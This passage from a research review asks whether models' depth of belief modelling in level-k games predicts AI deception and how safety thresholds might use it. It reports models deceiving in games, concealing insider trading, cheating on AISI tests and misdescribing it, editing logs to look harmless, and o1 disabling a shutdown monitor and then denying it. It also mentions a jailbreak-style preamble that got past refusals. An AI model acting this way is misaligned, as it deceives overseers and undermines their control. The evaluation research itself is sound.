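When a is 14 or more, a − 3 is best, because it earns at least 21. When a is between 11 and 13, a + 7 is best, because it earns between 21 and 23. The sequence therefore falls by 3 until it reaches 11, 12 or 13, then jumps up by 7.

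| Level | Number expected from both neighbours | Best choice | Expected points | Result of always subtracting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No expectation | 20 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 17 | 27 | 17 |
| 2 | 17 | 14 | 24 | 14 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | 21 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 18 | 21 | 8 |
| 5 | 18 | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| 6 | 15 | 12 | 22 | 2 |
| 7 | 12 | 19 | 22 | None |
| 8 | 19 | 16 | 26 | None |
| 9 | 16 | 13 | 23 | None |

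A level-10 player expects 13 and chooses 20, the same as a level-0 player, so the game can distinguish only levels 0 to 9. A model that always subtracts 3 starts giving wrong answers at level 4, and none of them is the right answer for another level.

### When the model knows its opponent's level

Zhang and Sarkar tested four models on these two games and two others. In their all-pay auction, both players pay their bids, from 0 to 10, and the higher bidder wins 12. A level-0 player bids 0, and players bid one more at each higher level. In their Nash demand game, two players each demand between 1 and 20. If the demands add up to 20 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, the player with the lower demand gets 80% of it and the other gets nothing. A level-0 player demands 20, and players demand one less at each higher level, down to 11 at level 9. At level 10, the best demand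 is 9.

In one version of the test, the models were told their opponent's level, which ranged from 0 to 9, and the correct choice was that of a player one level higher, from 1 to 10. In the other, they saw only a record of the opponent's past choices. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the correct level exactly. For the second version, it uses the least noisy records.

| Game | Information about the opponent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.6 27B | Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
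|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20, changed numbers | Level | 49.0 | 91.0 | 88.5 | 89.5 |
| All-pay auction | Level | 54.0 | 92.5 | 87.5 | 91.0 |
| Nash demand | Level | 49.0 | 83.5 | 88.0 | 86.5 |
| Ring 11–20 | Level | 41.1 | 86.0 | 71.1 | 86.7 |
| 11–20, changed numbers | Past play | 81.0 | 90.5 | 90.0 | 80.5 |
| All-pay auction | Past play | 14.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 18.0 |
| Nash demand | Past play | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
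| Ring 11–20 | Past play | 61.1 | 64.4 | 65.6 | 55.0 |

When they knew the level, three of the models were usually right, though Gemma became less reliable at levels 9 and 10. Their scores in Ring 11–20 are the best evidence that they did more than extend a simple pattern, because always subtracting 3 would give the right answer at only three of the nine levels that counted.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older Anthropic model, was within one level of the correct answer at least 91% of the time in every game. Beyond level 4, it usually stopped one level short, although the individual steps in its written reasoning were sound. For example, it tended to expect a level-5 opponent to make a level-4 choice, and then replied correctly to that choice.

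Sonnet's shortfall may be due more to the wording of the prompts than to depth. The prompts described opponents up to level 3 in words, such as "a basic strategic thinker", but identified deeper ones by number. Sonnet starts to fall short where the prompts switch to numbers, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of wording from that of depth.

These results also do not mean that the models can follow ten layers of nested belief. Working up from level 0 takes much less memory, and the models could write out each step. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged about 88% across the four games, but without extended reasoning it got most of HopToM's fourth-order questions wrong.

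### Working out the level from past play

Carrying out a recursion is different from working out how many steps it should have. A model that is given its opponent's level, say level 5, can start from level 0 and count upwards. A used-car seller isn't given a buyer's level, so he has to estimate how suspicious she is from what she says and does.

In the past-play version, a model could look up 30 choices that its opponent had supposedly made against other players. Zhang and Sarkar generated these choices with some random error. The probability of each choice was proportional to

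exp(λ × relative payoff),

where the relative payoff runs from 0 for the worst choice to 1 for the best, given what the opponent expects. The higher λ is, the more often the opponent makes the best choice. Even at λ = 10, the highest setting they used, accuracy was only 10–18% in the all-pay auction and under 3% in the Nash demand game.

These low scores do not necessarily mean that the models misjudged the opponent. Zhang and Sarkar counted a choice as correct only if it was the best reply to an opponent who never makes mistakes, but these opponents did make mistakes, which often changes the best reply. In the all-pay auction, a level-5 opponent bids 5 about 63% of the time and 6 about 23% of the time. The "correct" bid of 6 earns 3.0 points on average against this opponent, while a bid of 7 earns 3.9. This might explain why the models were within one level of the official answer in 78–90%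 of auction trials.

The difference is larger in the Nash demand game. A level-5 opponent demands 15 about half the time and nearly always less than 15 otherwise. The official reply, 14, earns 5.5 on average, but 12 earns 8.4. A model could therefore get no credit even if it identified the opponent's level correctly and made the most profitable demand.

The same problem affects one of the clearest apparent failures in the changed 11–20 game. Against level-9 opponents, who usually ask for 52, the models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials, when the official answer was 50. These opponents ask for 52 only about 76% of the time, so asking for 50 earns about 68 on average, less than the guaranteed 70 from asking for 70. The models had also identified the opponent almost exactly in their stated beliefs. More generally, with the least noisy records, their stated beliefs closely followed the opponent's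 true level, even at the two ends of the range, where their choices did not.

High scores in this version are not good evidence of depth either. If the record shows an opponent repeatedly asking for 60, a model can reply with 58 after one step of reasoning. It doesn't have to identify 60 as the level-5 choice or work out why anyone would make that choice.

### What the models said they were doing

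The written reasoning gives a second estimate of depth. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each explanation without seeing the final choice and noted what the player expected its opponent to do. A player that expects a level-4 choice is reasoning at level 5. Zhang and Sarkar compared this level with the level of the player's actual choice.

When the models knew their opponent's level, the two estimates were nearly identical at every depth. When they had only noisier records of past play, the estimates diverged. Zhang and Sarkar warn that even the close agreement is probably overstated, because they could compare only trials in which both the belief and the choice matched a single level, which excludes a larger share of the confused trials. Agreement also does not prove that the written reasoning produced the choice.

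They also recorded how often a model explicitly described its opponent as thinking about the model's own choice, as in "the opponent expects me to choose 15". They call this explicit mentalising. The figures below cover all the past-play trials, including the noisier ones.

| Model | Accuracy without explicit mentalising | Accuracy with it | Share of trials with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10.4% | 21.4% | 65.7% |
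| Gemma 4 31B | 15.7% | 20.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 12.4% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.3% | 40.3% | 6.0% |

Every model was more accurate in the trials where it mentalised, but this is only a correlation. The figures combine four games and three levels of noise, and models may mentalise more when the opponent's pattern is easy to see. The models that mentalised more also did not do better overall. With the columns combined, Sonnet, which mentalised least, was about 21% accurate, and DeepSeek, which mentalised most, was about 18% accurate. An experiment that told models to mentalise in some trials and not in others would better test whether mentalising helps.

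### Remembering the answer

A model may also make a sophisticated choice because it has seen the game before. Teo (2026) argues in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that this explains much of the play of Qwen 2.5, an older family of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On this view, a model recognises the type of game and plays at a level it associates with that type, without working out what the situation requires.

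Teo first had the models play the guessing game with a multiplier of two-thirds. Larger models generally guessed lower, as if they were taking more steps, but the largest guessed 44.44 almost every time. No number of steps down from 50 gives that guess, but it is exactly two steps down from 100. A 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 when heavily compressed, 44.5 when less compressed and 39.2 when uncompressed. The guess of 0.9 seems to be a side effect of compression, although it would imply about ten steps of reasoning if counted from 50.

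Teo also used a repeated public goods game, in which four players each decide how much of 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gains from contributions but each player earns more by keeping their tokens. People start by contributing about half and give less each round. The models' contributions generally stayed flat or rose. The largest model gave more when the game had no fixed end, which suggests it recognised the type of game, but it usually kept contributing even when it was told which round was the last.

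This fits Teo's explanation, but training might have made the model cooperative for other reasons. Teo describes the theory as an account of behaviour rather than of what happens inside the model, and notes that some larger models stop cooperating in the last round.

Changing a familiar game's payoffs tests the explanation more directly, because giving a remembered answer can then lower the player's score. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) did this with 12 models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. One game changed the repeated prisoner's dilemma so that cooperation was the better choice in every round. Qwen3-32B cooperated in rounds one to nine and then defected in 32% of final rounds, as if it were still playing the original game.

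In an ultimatum game over 100 points, Bin Tareaf gave responders 40 points for refusing, so they should have refused any lower offer. Only one of the 12 models consistently did so, and it was the only one specially trained in reasoning. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is close to where people are usually thought to start accepting in the ordinary game.

Wording can affect a model's choices as much as payoffs do. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two options in the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. An estimate of depth based on one wording could be just as sensitive to changes in wording.

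Larger models adapt better to altered games, though not fully. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1, which are now old. Renaming the moves in familiar games had little effect on the stronger models. Another version tripled the stakes when rock meets paper in rock-paper-scissors. The equilibrium strategy is then to play scissors 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% each, but many models still played each move about a third of the time. An opponent who always plays paper would win an average of two-thirds of a point per round from them.

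Unfamiliar games prevent a model from relying on remembered answers. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, gave Qwen3.5-9B random payoff tables for two-player zero-sum games, with no names or stories. The model did perfectly on textbook games, but its success rate on the unnamed ones was 34% with two moves per player, 18% with three and 2% with five, even with four attempts per game. Always choosing the single move with the best worst case did much better, at 72%, 74% and 28%.

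A model that fails like this has not calculated the answer, but it may still be able to learn how. After Nie and colleagues trained the same model on solved games with two or three moves, its success rate on games with five moves rose to 61%. They measured only whether the model found an equilibrium, which does not reveal its level-k depth. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also identifies this general weakness of equilibrium scores.

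### What a sound test would need

New games prevent models from relying on remembered answers, and researchers can now produce them in large numbers. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala, 2026) generates them automatically. But a new game does not necessarily distinguish levels of reasoning. Many of the games that Manning and Horton generated have a dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the other player does, so level 1 and all higher levels make the same choice. Each new game therefore has to meet Zhang and Sarkar's condition, and its sequence of choices should be hard to extend from the first few steps. Repeating the game with different labels and option orders would show whether the result depends on how the game is presented.

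A test also has to distinguish models that work out an opponent's level from models that already know it. One way would be to show a model how an opponent behaved in one game and then have it play a different game against the same opponent. The model would have to estimate the opponent's depth from the first game and work out what that depth implies in the second, rather than simply reply to the opponent's most common choice. Simulated opponents suit this test better than people, whose depth often changes from one type of game to another. Some of the simulated opponents should choose at random, to detect models that treat random play as strategic.

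A model's score should depend on how much its choice earns against the opponent it faced, including that opponent's mistakes. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025) defines strategic thinking as forming beliefs about others, evaluating possible actions and choosing on the basis of those beliefs. Recording all three would show whether a model misjudged its opponent, miscalculated its reply, or made a sensible choice that the scoring rule did not reward. To find out whether a model has an advantage over people, researchers would also need people to play the same games against the same opponents, with as much time and scratch paper as the model had.

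## Whether deception by AI systems depends on modelling depth

Nested questions and number games measure how deeply a model can reason about others. These tests help predict how well a model can deceive only if models that reason more deeply also deceive better. Some experiments suggest that deeper reasoners do deceive better, at least when the target is suspicious. In others, a model influenced people very effectively while finding out almost nothing about what they believed.

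### Misleading a burglar

Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, tested ten models on scenarios where reaching a goal required misleading someone. In one, a burglar asks which of two rooms contains an expensive object, and the model has to recommend a room. To protect the object from a trusting burglar, the model should point to the wrong room, which requires the second-order belief "he will think it is there". In a harder version, a friend warns the model that the burglar knows it plans to trick him. The model should then double bluff by pointing to the right room, expecting him to try the other one.

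Hagendorff also gave the models matching prediction tasks, in which they had to say where a trusting or suspicious person would look. The table shows how often the two best models answered correctly in the room scenarios, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Task | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict where a trusting person will look | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Predict where a suspicious person will look | 85.8% | 95.4% |
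| Mislead a trusting burglar | 89.6% | 98.3% |
| Mislead a suspicious burglar | 5.8% | 11.7% |
| Mislead a suspicious burglar, with a prompt to reason step by step | 3.3% | 70.0% |

Both models scored far below chance against the suspicious burglar. Hagendorff suggests that ChatGPT mistook the task for the easier one. A fixed rule of lying to burglars would produce the same pattern, since lying works only when the burglar does not expect it.

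GPT-4's failure is more surprising, because it could nearly always predict where a suspicious person would look but rarely used that prediction when choosing what to say. Its score rose to 70% when Hagendorff prompted it to think step by step about everyone's intentions, beliefs and knowledge. In a similar scenario with labelled boxes, its score rose only from 62% to 73%, so the size of the improvement depends on the scenario.

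Across all ten models, those that better understood first-order false beliefs were also better at simple deception, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.67 in the two kinds of scenario. But ten models is a small sample, and the stronger ones are better at most tasks, which could explain the correlations.

Shkolnikov objects that the prompts supplied much of what the models needed to deceive. They described what the burglar knew, so the model never had to infer a hidden state of mind, and they gave it a goal that required deception. Hagendorff included the goal because he did not want to assume that language models have intentions of their own. The tests therefore show that the models could carry out a deception, but not that they would choose to.

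In similar scenarios without the goal, the two models gave the deceptive answer only 17% of the time on average. A preamble that encouraged ruthless scheming, with wording to get past the models' refusals, raised GPT-4's rate in the room scenario from 0.4% to 59.6%. The preamble didn't teach GPT-4 to handle more layers of belief, so modelling depth is unlikely to explain the increase. Depth mainly affects how well a model can deceive rather than how often it does.

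### Games with hidden roles

Social deduction games also give players their goal, but players have to work out what the others suspect. In Mafia, for example, a few players secretly belong to the mafia, and the rest try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. Keller and Eisenmann describe another such game, Hoodwinked (O'Gara, 2023), in which larger models deceived smaller ones. This fits the relative-advantage claim, but larger models also tend to write and argue better, so modelling depth may not be the reason.

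Kao (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, ran 35 games of Mafia among copies of GPT-4o, then used GPT-4 Turbo to guess from the transcripts who was in the mafia. Its guesses were less accurate than for games between people, and Kao concludes that the models deceived more effectively. But the mafia may have been hard to spot simply because all the players were copies of the same model and wrote alike.

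Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, separated the deceiver's skill from everyone else's. In their simplified game, a mafioso, a detective and a villager hold two rounds of discussion and then vote. The detective knows who the mafioso is and has to convince the villager, who knows nothing. If p is the probability that the mafioso wins, their formula is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d),

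where m measures how well the mafioso deceives, d how well the detective gets the truth across, and v how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. If m − d is 1 and v is 1, the mafioso wins 73% of the time. If v is 2, the figure rises to 88%, because a more responsive villager is easier to mislead when the mafioso is the more convincing speaker. If v is 0, the villager votes at random and the mafioso's skill makes no difference.

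Costa and Vicente estimated these values from 14,000 games among ten models that are now old. The formula also predicted results well for player combinations they had left out of the estimates. Larger models had no consistent advantage. As the villager, the lightweight Grok 3 Mini was right 85.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4, then one of Anthropic's leading models, was right 50.6% of the time. As the detective, GPT-5 Mini nearly always revealed its information in the first round, whereas in 70% of its games Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role. A mafioso's success therefore depended heavily on which models played the other roles.

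Nearly every mafioso responded to the detective by accusing the detective in return. A player can follow the rule "accuse your accuser" without nested beliefs. Costa and Vicente think success depended on how well a model carried out the tactic, but they did not measure whether better belief modelling contributed to this.

*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) varies modelling depth directly. An agent either acts on its own preferences or models the other player's beliefs and tries to change them. But the design assumes that an agent cannot deceive without modelling beliefs, so it cannot test whether deception requires a minimum depth.

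### Training a model to spot deceivers

Belief modelling might also help a target resist deception. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, tested this with a version of Avalon, a game in which three good players try to identify two evil players sabotaging the group's missions. They created 250 games with dialogue written by language models and added an investigator's written reasoning for each round. This reasoning covered how suspicious each player seemed, what each player believed and, for strong suspects, what the suspect wanted the investigator to believe.

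Qwen3-8B, a small model, was then trained on 225 of the games, with material that included nested beliefs, and tested on the other 25. Its best version correctly named both evil players in 18 games, up from 12 before training. The four leading models are much larger, but only Claude Opus 5.5 matched that score. GPT-5.6 Sol named both in 16 games, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 12.

It is less clear whether the nested beliefs helped. The best version also learned to label players' tactics, such as half-truths and reverse accusations, and the main results include no detector trained without the nested beliefs. A comparison between two sets of training rewards suggests that other parts of the training mattered more. Both sets gave the model the same reward for correctly handling nested beliefs about strong suspects, but the revised set also rewarded it for forming accurate hypotheses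 and for suspecting the evil players more than the good ones. Among detectors that learned only the investigator's reasoning, the revision raised the share of games in which they correctly named both evil players from 33% to 64%. The unchanged reward for nested beliefs cannot explain this increase.

The deceivers in these games were also scripted. Saad and colleagues assigned each player a tactic and a skill level, and a language model wrote lines to match. In 20 games between people, the best detector identified both deceivers seven times, up from four before training. With the revised rewards, detectors that did not learn tactics averaged eight games, the same as before training, although their judgements in individual rounds improved.

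### Persuasion without knowing the target's mind

The best evidence against a close link between belief modelling and influence comes from *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). The study compared o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, with people in a game called MindGames. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows all nine facts about how the three proposals affect three things, such as safety, speed of development and public trust, but the target knows only some of them.

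Suppose the target likes all three and initially prefers proposal C. If it learns that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, it switches to A, which is what the persuader wants. But if it also learns that B speeds up development and increases public trust, it chooses B. The persuader therefore has to reveal two particular facts and hold back two others. Someone who reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, succeeds with probability

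(7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance that the remaining choices include both useful ones. The probability peaks at about 7.5%, when n is 6.

In half of the set-ups, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the others, the persuader had to ask or infer it. Moore and colleagues also used three kinds of target:

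- **A rational bot.** It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and only relevant facts could change its choice. The human results came from 124 persuaders in an earlier study.
- **People playing a role.** Each target received a set of values and a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those values. This experiment had 152 participants.
- **People with their own values.** Moore and colleagues estimated these from a survey. This experiment had 79 participants.

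| Target | Target's knowledge and values | Success, human persuaders | Success, o3 | o3's lead (percentage points) | Games (people, o3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 29% | 6% | −23 | About 200 each |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 22% | 65% | +43 | About 200 each |
| People playing a role | Hidden | 34% | 51% | +17 | 44, 43 |
| People playing a role | Revealed | 35% | 66% | +31 | 62, 35 |
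| People with their own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% | +6 | 57, 23 |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 54% | 94% | +40 | 48, 18 |

Against people, o3's lead was statistically significant only when it could see what they knew and valued. The samples are also small, and the 94% figure represents 17 of 18 games. Moore and colleagues excluded 182 of 413 games in the second experiment and 224 of 422 in the third because the target's initial choice did not fit the target's values.

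When o3 had to discover the bot's knowledge and values, it did no better than chance. It revealed 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions per game, while people revealed 2.5 and asked 6.1. A persuader who revealed five facts at random would have won 7.4% of the time, slightly more often than o3 did.

A lack of depth does not explain this failure, because the game requires the same second-order beliefs whether the bot's mind is hidden or revealed, and o3 handled them well when it could see them. It struggled when it had to find out what they were. Nested story questions would not detect this weakness, because the story already states who saw what. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in an older model, o1-preview. The researchers who tested o3 caution that trouble planning over several turns, or with a partner who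 volunteers nothing, could also explain its result.

When people were playing a role and their values were hidden, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game but succeeded about half the time. Moore and colleagues calculated that the facts it revealed would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of those games. Part of the difference arose because the bot kept its first choice when two proposals seemed equally good, whereas a person might side with the persuader. People also volunteered information that the bot would not have disclosed. But since the facts o3 revealed would rarely have persuaded the bot, o3 must also have influenced people in other ways, such as through rhetoric. In one conversation, it tried to change what the target valued by arguing that tight safety controls can hide problems.

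### Persuasion and deception

Unlike deception, persuasion does not require the target to believe something false, but the two largely overlap in the bot version of MindGames. The bot would choose a different proposal if it knew all the facts, so a successful persuader leaves it falsely believing that the persuader's proposal is best. By Sobel's definition this is deceptive even if every statement is true, because fuller disclosure would have brought the bot closer to the truth.

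A persuader can succeed with people without giving them a false belief. People might accept a proposal that is just as good for them, or come to care about different things. In the role-playing experiment, their choices were almost never worse for them than the bot's choices would have been. The persuader also did not have to hide an aim or keep a story consistent when someone checked it. So o3's advantage over human persuaders does not show that it would be better at deceiving people.

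The bot results are more relevant to deception, and they depend on what the deceiver already knows. An agent that meets a stranger has to discover the stranger's beliefs, which is where o3 failed. But o3 succeeded 65% of the time in the version closer to the situation of an agent with access to someone's emails or purchase history. A low score at drawing out information would be falsely reassuring about that agent.

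### Cheating on cybersecurity tests

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models had cheated on its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action outside a task's rules or scope. Every model it checked tried to cheat in some runs. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives rates from 7.8% to 14.1% for five models, with 475 runs each.

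Constantin also writes that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked. AISI more cautiously reports that the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and that they called it wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged an action, they often described it as allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect a genuine misunderstanding. AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying that the models intended to deceive.

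Little of this behaviour requires belief modelling. A model can take a forbidden shortcut without considering anyone's beliefs. It could also give a false account of its actions without intending to deceive, either because it misunderstood the rules or because it had learned to describe its own work favourably. A deliberate denial would require the second-order belief "they will think I followed the rules". A third-order belief would be useful only if the model expected the questioner to be suspicious.

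The models' written reasoning does not show which of these happened. They often wrote nothing about the forbidden action, and one model, Claude Opus 4.7, decides when to write out its reasoning. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. This suggests that it recognised the rule, but not that it was thinking about what a questioner would later believe. A better test would be to ask the model about the same action twice, telling it once that the questioner has a full record of the run and once that no record exists. If denials were more common when the model was told that no record existed, this would be evidence that it was responding to what the questioner could know.

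AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable, and it attributes the differences between models partly to how developers trained them. More capable models might still hide their cheating better. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker describes a separate incident in which a real person challenged an agent and the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Third-order reasoning would be useful for responding to suspicion in this way.

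### Telling the explanations apart

A model could deceive well because it models beliefs, is generally capable, argues well and knows a lot, has learned habits that work, or has targets that are easy to fool.

General capability is hard to separate from belief modelling, since the tests may measure both. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, studied how a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answers false-belief questions. They found a mechanism that tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. This mechanism is also useful for questions about an out-of-date photograph, so it is not specific to minds. The model may also use some belief-specific processing, but a correlation between false-belief scores and deception, like the one Hagendorff found, could still arise because both depend on this general ability.

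Experiments that change only what the target knows give more specific evidence. In Shkolnikov's stock-trading experiments, a model had to tell a manager whether it had received inside information. The prompt said either that the manager already knew or that she had no information beyond the report. The preference for concealment was higher when she did not know than when she did, by 33 percentage points in Gemma 4 26B and 13 points in Qwen 3.6 27B. Better rhetoric or broader knowledge would not explain these differences, because each model was asked the same question in both conditions.

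However, the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 and 25 points when the question was phrased positively, but only 8 and 1 points when phrased negatively. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a further problem with such experiments. Changing the prompt may lead a model to play a different role, which is hard to distinguish from a change in what it believes.

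Shkolnikov also found evidence that ready-made tactics influence concealment. One prompt included a reason for the model to hide the source of its trade, and another included both the reason and a way to do it, which was to attribute the trade to public analysis. Including the tactic increased the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, compared with the motive alone. The models might still be able to invent such a tactic themselves.

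| Explanation | A finding that supports it | A finding it does not easily explain |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | Larger models deceived smaller ones in Hoodwinked | Larger models had no consistent advantage in Costa and Vicente's game |
| Rhetoric and knowledge | o3 persuaded people with facts that would rarely have moved the bot | Concealment changed with what the manager knew |
| Learned habits | Supplying a tactic greatly increased concealment | GPT-4 did much better against the suspicious burglar after reasoning about beliefs |
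| Easy targets | Claude Sonnet 4 voted at chance as the villager | o3 often won against a bot that only relevant facts could move |
| Nested modelling | Concealment changed with what the manager knew | o3 persuaded people while asking them almost nothing |

The evidence for nested modelling mostly concerns second-order beliefs. Only Hagendorff's task with a suspicious burglar clearly required more, and its prompt stated the burglar's suspicion outright, so the model could succeed by working out that he would do the opposite of what it recommended. Current models' low scores on questions that need four or five layers are therefore weak evidence of how well they can mislead a trusting person.

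None of these experiments changed only the number of layers of belief a model could handle. Hagendorff's step-by-step prompt comes closest, because it directed the models' attention to beliefs. But it also let them do other reasoning, such as keeping track of which object was in which room, which they often got wrong.

A cleaner experiment would have a model try to deceive both trusting and suspicious targets, and give it a program that tracks nested beliefs, similar to HopTrace, in half of its attempts. If the model's ability to track nested beliefs limits its deception, the program should help mainly against the suspicious targets. If it helped equally against both, it would probably be making the whole task easier. If it helped against neither, the model's main difficulty might be finding out what the target believes, as it was for o3 with the bot.

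## What depth measurements can support in a risk threshold

Developers have to decide which safeguards a model needs before anyone has settled how modelling depth affects deception. Many large developers use thresholds, applying extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability. Such a threshold could use a measure of depth in two ways, each relying on a different claim about depth.

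### Absolute and relative thresholds

Under an absolute threshold, the safeguards apply to any model that can handle beliefs of a fixed order n, whoever it is dealing with. This relies on the minimum-depth claim, because n is chosen on the grounds that a shallower model could not deceive on purpose. If the safeguards become stricter at each higher order, the threshold also relies on the continued-scaling claim, for which the evidence is poor.

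A relative threshold applies if the model can out-reason the people or systems that check its work. It relies on the relative-advantage claim. Whoever sets it has to measure both the model and its checkers on the same tasks, with the same materials.

The threshold n is hard to choose. Misleading a trusting person takes a second-order belief, so theory suggests a threshold of two. But someone also has to set a pass mark, the share of correct answers that counts as handling second-order beliefs. With a pass mark of 50%, GPT-6 Sol would have passed at second order on HopToM, the story test in which every layer matters, and Claude Opus 5.5 would have failed with 33%. Yet Claude Opus 5.5 did far better when it could choose from a list of answers, so the safeguards it gets could depend on the answer format. Setting n at four would avoid flagging nearly every capable model, but plain lies and most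 lies to suspicious people need fewer than four layers.

It is hard to decide whose depth a relative threshold should use. Suppose an agent's report goes to a trusting manager and a suspicious auditor. If either can approve it, the agent only has to fool the manager, but if both must approve it, the agent's task may be harder than fooling the auditor alone. In the coin game, for example, no single message fools both a receiver who believes it and one who assumes the opposite, because a lie sends the second receiver to the coin and the truth sends the first one there.

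Replacing an experienced auditor with a new one may also move an agent above the threshold, even if the agent hasn't changed. An auditor with a full record of the agent's actions can check its report against that record without modelling its beliefs, so she could catch an agent that models beliefs several layers deeper than she does.

### What developers test

Theory of mind was more prominent in early safety testing than it is in current thresholds. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) listed deception, including the ability to predict a lie's effect on a person, among the dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, the safety report that accompanies the model, described tests by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. GPT-4o was good at answering questions about other people's beliefs but weak at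 applying that reasoning when acting as an agent. Apollo thought the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

Later the same year, Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 and examined the model's behaviour more directly. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025) describe one scenario in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*. The model learns that a monitoring mechanism will shut it down if it departs from its intended purpose, which conflicts with the task it has been given. It may then edit a configuration file to switch the mechanism off. When evaluators ask what happened, it may deny knowing anything, which Apollo calls doubling down. According to Aoshima and Akiyama, o1 showed the ability to scheme in every respect Apollo tested.

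Phuong and colleagues (2025) built tests for stealth and situational awareness, two abilities that a scheming model would need. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a level for these two abilities. The company defines stealth as the ability to get around basic oversight mechanisms, and situational awareness as the ability to discover and use relevant details of the model's deployment. A model reaches the level when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The company then carries out periodic risk assessments, which may cover how the model tends to behave and how good the defences are. A separate, exploratory level for harmful manipulation depends on how far the model can change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

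OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for loss of control, which the company also calls exploratory. A model in the lowest tier deceives only in narrow scenarios with heavy prompting. In the middle tier, it can reliably evade detection across various evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. In the highest tier, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework partly overlaps with this one. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and undermining safeguards as research categories, meaning possible sources of severe harm that do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the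 Preparedness Framework.

The threshold for misaligned AI in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) depends on both a system's abilities and its circumstances. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and "subterfuge". Anthropic still listed this July version as current on 2 December 2026.

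None of these three companies sets a threshold at any order of belief. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which takes a similar approach. The law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gives the ability to evade human oversight as an example of a dangerous capability and misalignment as an example of a dangerous tendency. OpenAI wrote its three tiers partly to comply with this code, and they don't specify a depth level either.

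These thresholds are mostly relative, since whether a model can evade detection depends on who or what is trying to detect it. But they compare results rather than depth, so a model that gets past its monitors counts as evading them whether it modelled their beliefs, followed a learned habit or found a gap in the logging. They therefore match the harm better than a depth threshold would.

A model reaches a threshold based on the ability to evade oversight only once it already has that ability. A measure of depth could give an earlier warning if depth developed first, but that seems doubtful for the higher orders. Leading models of 2026 still got most of HopToM's fourth-order questions wrong when they answered directly, yet o1 was giving evaluators false denials in 2024. A threshold at fourth order would probably have given no warning of those denials.

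### A proposal to measure theory of mind for safety

Aoshima and Akiyama propose bringing theory of mind back into safety testing, more for diagnosis than as a threshold. When a model disables its monitoring and then lies about it, developers can train it not to do so again. That may be enough if the behaviour was only a learned pattern of words, but if it came from a general ability to work out what overseers know and want, the model may do something similar in a different setting. Theory-of-mind tests are meant to help developers tell which of these explanations is right.

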